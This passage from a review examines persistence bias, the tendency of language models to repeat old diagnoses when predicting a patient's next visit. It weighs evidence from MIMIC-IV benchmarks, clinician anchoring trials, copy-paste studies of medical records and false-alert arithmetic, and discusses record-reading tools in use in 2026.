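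Cutting the record to the latest visit can also lead a model to present a long-standing disease as new. EviCare partly avoids this by checking the full history when it removes old diagnoses from the candidates, even though its novel prompt includes only one visit.

### Rewriting the history

A more selective remedy is to keep a summary of the patient and revise it as illnesses change. Lu, Tamo and colleagues (2026) tested this on MIMIC-IV in *LLM-as-RNN*. After each visit, the language model compares its prediction with the true diagnoses and rewrites a short summary for the next visit, so it can correct an outdated statement instead of adding to it.

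The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each predicted main diagnosis matched the true one.

| What the model receives besides the current visit | Main diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.0% |
| All earlier visits | 35.0% |
| A summary of each earlier visit | 43.4% |
| A summary rewritten using the true diagnoses | 55.2% |
| A summary rewritten using a language model's criticism | 30.8% |

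Rewriting worked well only when the feedback included the true diagnoses. It did worse than including all earlier visits when the feedback came from a language model. Hospitals normally know the diagnoses from one visit before the next, so the better result is plausible in practice, but it would depend on accurate coding.

The test provides little evidence about novel diagnoses because Lu and colleagues report no separate score for them. They also selected runs of consecutive visits on similar medical topics, which makes repeated diagnoses more common and sudden changes rarer. Although they describe the task as predicting the next visit, the prompt includes the current visit's symptoms, test results and hospital course, so the model is mostly diagnosing a patient who is already in hospital.

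One of their examples shows how a rewritten summary could make persistence bias worse. A patient with leukaemia came in for chemotherapy, and the model predicted that the disease was in remission, when it had in fact relapsed. The model then added an instruction to its summary to "prioritize active disease states over remission status". This made sense for that visit, but if the patient later recovered, the same instruction would favour predicting an illness the patient no longer had.

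Labelling each past diagnosis as resolved or continuing would be more direct. For example, a prompt could give the date of an influenza infection and mark it as resolved, while marking diabetes as continuing. Neither EviCare nor the rewritten summaries test the effect of such labels alone. MIMIC's billing codes don't record when an illness ended, so researchers would have to find this in doctors' notes or use the US government's list of chronic conditions as a rough guide. They could run the same model on the same patients with and without the labels, and compare how often it predicted each old illness with how often that illness returned.

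## Evidence on harm to patients and use in clinics

None of the experiments described so far followed a patient whose doctor acted on a model's prediction. The concern is that a model repeats an old diagnosis, a clinician or the patient accepts it, nobody examines an early sign of a new illness, and treatment starts late. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but separately and mostly without AI.

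| Step | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The model repeats an old diagnosis and misses a new one | Benchmarks on past hospital records, mostly with small open models |
| A clinician or patient accepts the answer | Experiments with wrong AI advice, none of them about repeated diagnoses |
| An early sign goes unexamined | A simulator trial and hospital data on clinicians who heard an earlier diagnosis from a person |
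| Treatment starts late | Reviews of diagnostic errors in general |

### Clinicians and earlier diagnoses

Clinicians also carry old diagnoses forward. Diagnostic momentum is the tendency of a diagnosis to gain acceptance as it passes from one clinician to the next, even without new evidence. It overlaps with anchoring on an early idea. Using earlier information can still be reasonable. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* points out that sound base rates can be useful anchors. A doctor who knows that a breathless patient has heart failure is right to suspect it as the cause.

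Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, tested the effect of a wrong earlier diagnosis in a randomised trial. Medical students and doctors each examined a mannequin that simulated a patient having a heart attack. An operator spoke for the patient and said that his family doctor had sent him to hospital. In one version the family doctor had called it an emergency, and in another he had suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Everything else about the patient was the same, and participants who heard the wrong diagnosis got an extra minute.

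| | Correct without an earlier diagnosis | Correct after the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 48 of 52 (92%) | 14 of 52 (27%) |
| Doctors | 20 of 21 (95%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The wrong diagnosis also changed treatment. Of the doctors who had heard no earlier diagnosis, 76% gave nitroglycerine, a heart drug, compared with 21% of those who had heard "embolism". But 21 of the 23 doctors in the misled group either made the right diagnosis or ordered the heart tracing that would probably have revealed it, so many of the errors might not have lasted long. The researchers stopped the doctors' part of the trial early because the difference was already large, and trials that stop for this reason tend to overestimate effects.

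A similar experiment found no loss of accuracy from wrong suggestions. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, gave medical interns six written referral letters. Some letters suggested the right diagnosis, some a wrong one, and some none. Average accuracy was 0.51 with a wrong suggestion and 0.46 with no suggestion, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the interns considered fewer possibilities after a wrong suggestion, 1.42 on average instead of 1.85.

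The two experiments may have had different results because the letters already contained the facts of the case, while Meyer's participants had to ask for them. In the misled group, students who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to get the diagnosis right. An old diagnosis may be most harmful when it stops someone from asking a question. If so, a model given only a finished record would be less affected by an old diagnosis than one that selects which questions to ask.

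Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in 108,019 emergency department visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with known heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1% of the visits, a nurse mentioned heart failure when writing down the reason for the visit, before the doctor arrived. The figures below are adjusted for differences between the patients.

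| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The 30-day rates were about the same, which suggests that patients in both groups were equally likely to have an embolism and that doctors took longer to find it when the nurse had mentioned heart failure. This delay is the closest real-world parallel to the feared harm from persistence bias. Every patient in the study already had heart failure in the record, and the difference was whether the nurse had mentioned it. An AI summary that opens with an old diagnosis could have the same effect, though nobody has tested this.

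The evidence for delayed diagnosis rests on very few patients. Nurses mentioned heart failure in about 4,400 visits, and doctors diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department in about two of them, based on the unadjusted rate of 0.05%. At the rate for visits without a mention, they would have diagnosed about eleven. Nurses also don't mention heart failure at random. The patient may have blamed it for the symptoms, or may have had swollen legs, which the data don't include. Ly and colleagues did not measure whether the delays hurt anyone, and they think anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis.

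*Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes a registry study of patients who went from the emergency department to an ordinary ward and needed intensive care within 48 hours. Anchoring was the most prominent bias in cases where the diagnoses disagreed. Hindsight can distort such judgements, because a doctor who kept to a wrong first diagnosis looks more stubborn once the right one is known. It can also distort accounts of single cases, such as *Vascular Anchoring Bias in a Type A Aortic Dissection Survivor* (Park, Koutentakis and colleagues, 2026), in which doctors were slow to recognise liver and urinary disease in a patient who had survived a torn aorta.

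### Wrong advice from a model

People also accept wrong answers from language models. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into GPT-4o's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

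The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the difference between the groups may come from good advice helping one of them. To measure the harm from bad advice alone, the researchers would have needed a group with no AI. They also chose the errors, so the trial measured the effect of wrong advice but not how often models give it. A repeated diagnosis might be harder to catch than an invented error because the patient's record appears to support it. But a doctor who knows the patient may recognise that the problem is an old one.

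Patients may be easier to mislead. In an MIT experiment reported by Digital Health Insights, members of the public compared doctors' answers to medical questions with an AI model's answers, without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI's answers even when those were wrong, and found them more thorough and easier to understand. But the questions were general, and someone reading about their own illness might notice a diagnosis that no longer applies.

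### How much of a record is copied

In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) measured copying in all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes, and found that 50.1% of the text was duplicated. The share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from notes by a different author.

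Smaller studies have produced very different figures for copying, partly because they measured different things. American Medical News (2013) describes a study of the assessment and plan sections in more than 2,000 notes from a Cleveland intensive care unit. At least a fifth of that text was copied in 82% of residents' notes and 74% of senior doctors' notes. A veterans' hospital study cited in *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* found copying in only 9% of progress notes, but it counted only matches of at least 40 words in a row.

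None of these figures is an error rate. "Type 2 diabetes, on metformin" may be as true at the tenth visit as at the first. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a reasonable response to software that makes staff start a new document for every visit. But copying can also spread a mistake until there are too many copies to correct.

### Diagnostic errors traced to copying

The best-known figure on harm from copying comes from Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013), in *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*. They searched the records of two US health systems for patients who returned unexpectedly or were hospitalized within 14 days of a primary care visit. Doctors reviewed a selection of these visits, along with some ordinary ones for comparison, and confirmed 190 diagnostic errors.

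Clinicians had pasted earlier notes into the note for that visit in 14 of the 190 cases (7.4%). Copying mistakes contributed to the error in five of those 14 (35.7%), or 2.6% of all 190 cases. AHRQ PSNet's *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* applies the 35% to all 190 errors, which overstates the number linked to copying more than tenfold. The same article cites a systematic review that found only two studies linking copying to clinical outcomes, including this one.

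Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the visits date from 2006 and 2007, when copying may have been less common. Singh and colleagues also don't report how often clinicians copied notes at visits without an error, so their data can't show whether copying makes errors more likely. Individual cases can still be severe. MacDonald discusses several cases involving copied or automatically inserted text in *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*. In one, a patient with a haematoma (a collection of blood) pressing on the spinal cord was still almost completely paralysed below the neck six months after emergency surgery.

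In Singh's data, five cases involved copying mistakes, but clinicians failed to review earlier documentation in about 29 (15.3%). An AI tool that reads the whole record might prevent some of these errors, even if it sometimes gives too much weight to an old diagnosis.

### How a prediction becomes history

A diagnosis in the record may have been wrong from the start. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and Beckman, 2017) compared the diagnoses primary care clinicians gave when referring patients with the specialists' final diagnoses. The two differed substantially in about a fifth of cases. These clinicians had asked for help, so the figure is probably lower for ordinary diagnoses. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* includes complaints from patients who found diabetes, cancer or HIV infection wrongly listed in their notes.

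A language model could add its own errors to a patient's record. Suppose it suggests an old diagnosis, a doctor leaves the suggestion in the note, and a coder bills for it. At the next visit, the diagnosis is part of the patient's history, with a recent date and a doctor's signature. The model is then more likely to repeat it, and nothing in the record shows that the entry came from a model.

The effect on the data could be large even if doctors reject most false suggestions. Suppose 1,000 patients have recovered from anaemia, and 30 of them have it again at the next visit. A model suggests anaemia for 400 patients, including all 30. If doctors accept one in ten of the 370 false suggestions, 37 patients without anaemia are diagnosed with it.

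| | Before the false entries | After the false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded recurrences | 30 | 67 |
| Share of the model's predictions that look correct | 7.5% | 17% |
| Predicted recurrences ÷ recorded recurrences | 13 | 6 |

The model's predictions are the same, but it now appears more than twice as precise, and its persistence bias appears to have halved. A new model trained on these records would learn that anaemia recurs in 6.7% of such patients instead of 3%. This effect adds to the copying for billing that Wornow and colleagues describe in coded records.

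No published study has followed a model's suggestion through this loop, so its size is unknown. It might not grow with every visit, since pasting an old note into the current one barely changed the models' overall accuracy in Koo's experiment. Hospitals could make the loop measurable by marking entries that began as AI suggestions. Researchers could then exclude those entries from training and test data unless a medical test or examination had confirmed them.

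### Tools in use in 2026

Language models that read patients' records are now in ordinary use. In September 2026, OpenAI added connections that let clinicians search patient charts from inside ChatGPT for Healthcare (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT*). One connects to Epic's record software (Bruce, 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*). Epic also has its own tool for outpatient visits, which uses AI to draw information from patients' records. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*).

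Patients can also connect their records to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, from January 2026, records from US healthcare providers arrive through a company called b.well, and users can add data from Apple Health and other wellness apps. The help page *Health in ChatGPT* describes the aim as helping people understand their information in context and "follow changes over time". A tool that did this well would counteract persistence bias by drawing attention to what has changed in the patient.

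No published trial, audit or incident report on these tools measures persistence bias. The benchmarks don't measure it in these tools either, because they tested other models on forecasting. A clinician might instead ask ChatGPT to find a fact in the record, such as when a patient last had a kidney test. In a summary, persistence bias would probably be less obvious than in a forecast. For example, the model might list a resolved illness as current or put a new symptom below a long list of old conditions.

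A hospital could use its existing records to check a tool for this bias. It could choose patients who developed a new illness, run the tool on their records as they stood a week before the diagnosis, and count how often the output mentioned the early signs. Running the tool on the records of similar patients who stayed well would show how often it raised the same concern mistakenly.

### Forecasting and diagnosis are different tasks

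A model that can't forecast a new illness may still recognise it when the patient arrives. Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of having pneumonia at the next visit. A forecasting model has only the old record, and at 2% pneumonia ranks far below the patient's diabetes. At the visit itself, the patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray. If 60% of patients with pneumonia have this combination and only 1% of the others do, the probability becomes

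(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 55%

The same model could now put pneumonia first. Next-visit tests usually leave out the facts a model would need to do this, as with Qu and Färber's patient who fell at home. A low score for novel diagnoses therefore doesn't show that a model would miss an illness when given its signs.

Tests of diagnosis give very different results from tests of forecasting. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a 2026 study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Researchers tested 21 language models, including GPT-5, on 29 standard cases, revealing each case in stages. Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information.

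The models did much worse near the start of a case. All of them failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses a doctor should consider before the tests are back. This stage is more like forecasting because the deciding facts are still missing. But the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning and web search, and newer models did better than older ones, so the tools hospitals now use may fail less often. Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their accuracy on final diagnoses.

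Good results on complete cases don't rule out persistence bias in clinics either. The study measured accuracy on standard cases and didn't test the effect of an old diagnosis in the record. In Meyer's study, a third of the doctors who had heard the wrong diagnosis misdiagnosed a patient with typical heart attack symptoms. In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, an earlier risk estimate shifted a model's new one, which suggests that language models can be influenced in the same way.

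The one-year gap in Gao and colleagues' onset tests also leaves out urgent illness. A model could do well on these tests by using slow risks such as age, smoking and high blood pressure, and still be useless for detecting that a patient is getting worse overnight. The tests on Stanford records have no gap, but they give one result for the whole year, so they don't show how well the model predicts illness in the first few days.

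### The cost of looking for new illness

Pushing a model towards new diagnoses also risks many false alerts, because most new illnesses are rare at any one visit. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients, or 1%, will develop a certain illness. If the model flags 80% of those 100 (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90% of the other 9,900 (its specificity), it flags 80 patients who will become ill and 990 who won't, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

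| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 60 | 495 | 8.3 |
| 80% | 90% | 80 | 990 | 12.4 |
| 80% | 99% | 80 | 99 | 1.2 |

The average doesn't show how many false alerts come with greater sensitivity. If a hospital lowers the alert threshold, moving from the top row to the middle one, it finds 20 more patients but adds 495 false alerts, or about 25 for each extra patient found. Raising specificity to 99% would eliminate most of the false alerts, but that requires a model that is better at distinguishing patients who have the condition from those who don't. Prompting the model to name more new diagnoses won't make it better at this.

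RAVEN's results are close to this example. In Gao and colleagues' two-year test, about 1.1% of cases developed heart failure, and flagging the 5% of cases with the highest scores identified 37% of those. For every 10,000 cases, that means 500 alerts, 41 true and 459 false, or about 11 false alerts for each true one. Among the 100 highest-scoring cases, 27% developed heart failure, so there were fewer than three false alerts for each true one. But if this test is about as large as the one for pancreatic cancer, those 27 are about 1% of all the cases that developed heart failure.

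The harm from a false alert depends on what follows. A second look at the chart takes a few minutes, while a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation and may reveal something harmless that leads to more tests. In Ly's data, for every 100 patients, doctors who had not seen a mention of heart failure tested 4.6 more for pulmonary embolism and diagnosed 0.15 more in the emergency department, or about 31 more patients tested for each additional embolism found there. Many doctors would accept this for a condition that can kill within hours, but not for one that can wait until the next appointment.

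A model that avoids old diagnoses could also miss the worsening of a chronic illness. In Singh's study, worsening heart failure accounted for 12 of the 209 missed diagnoses (some patients had more than one), second only to pneumonia with 14. It can cause new fluid in the lungs that needs treatment the same day. Next-visit scoring would usually still count it as a repeated diagnosis, so a model trained or prompted to favour novel diagnoses would be less likely to mention it.
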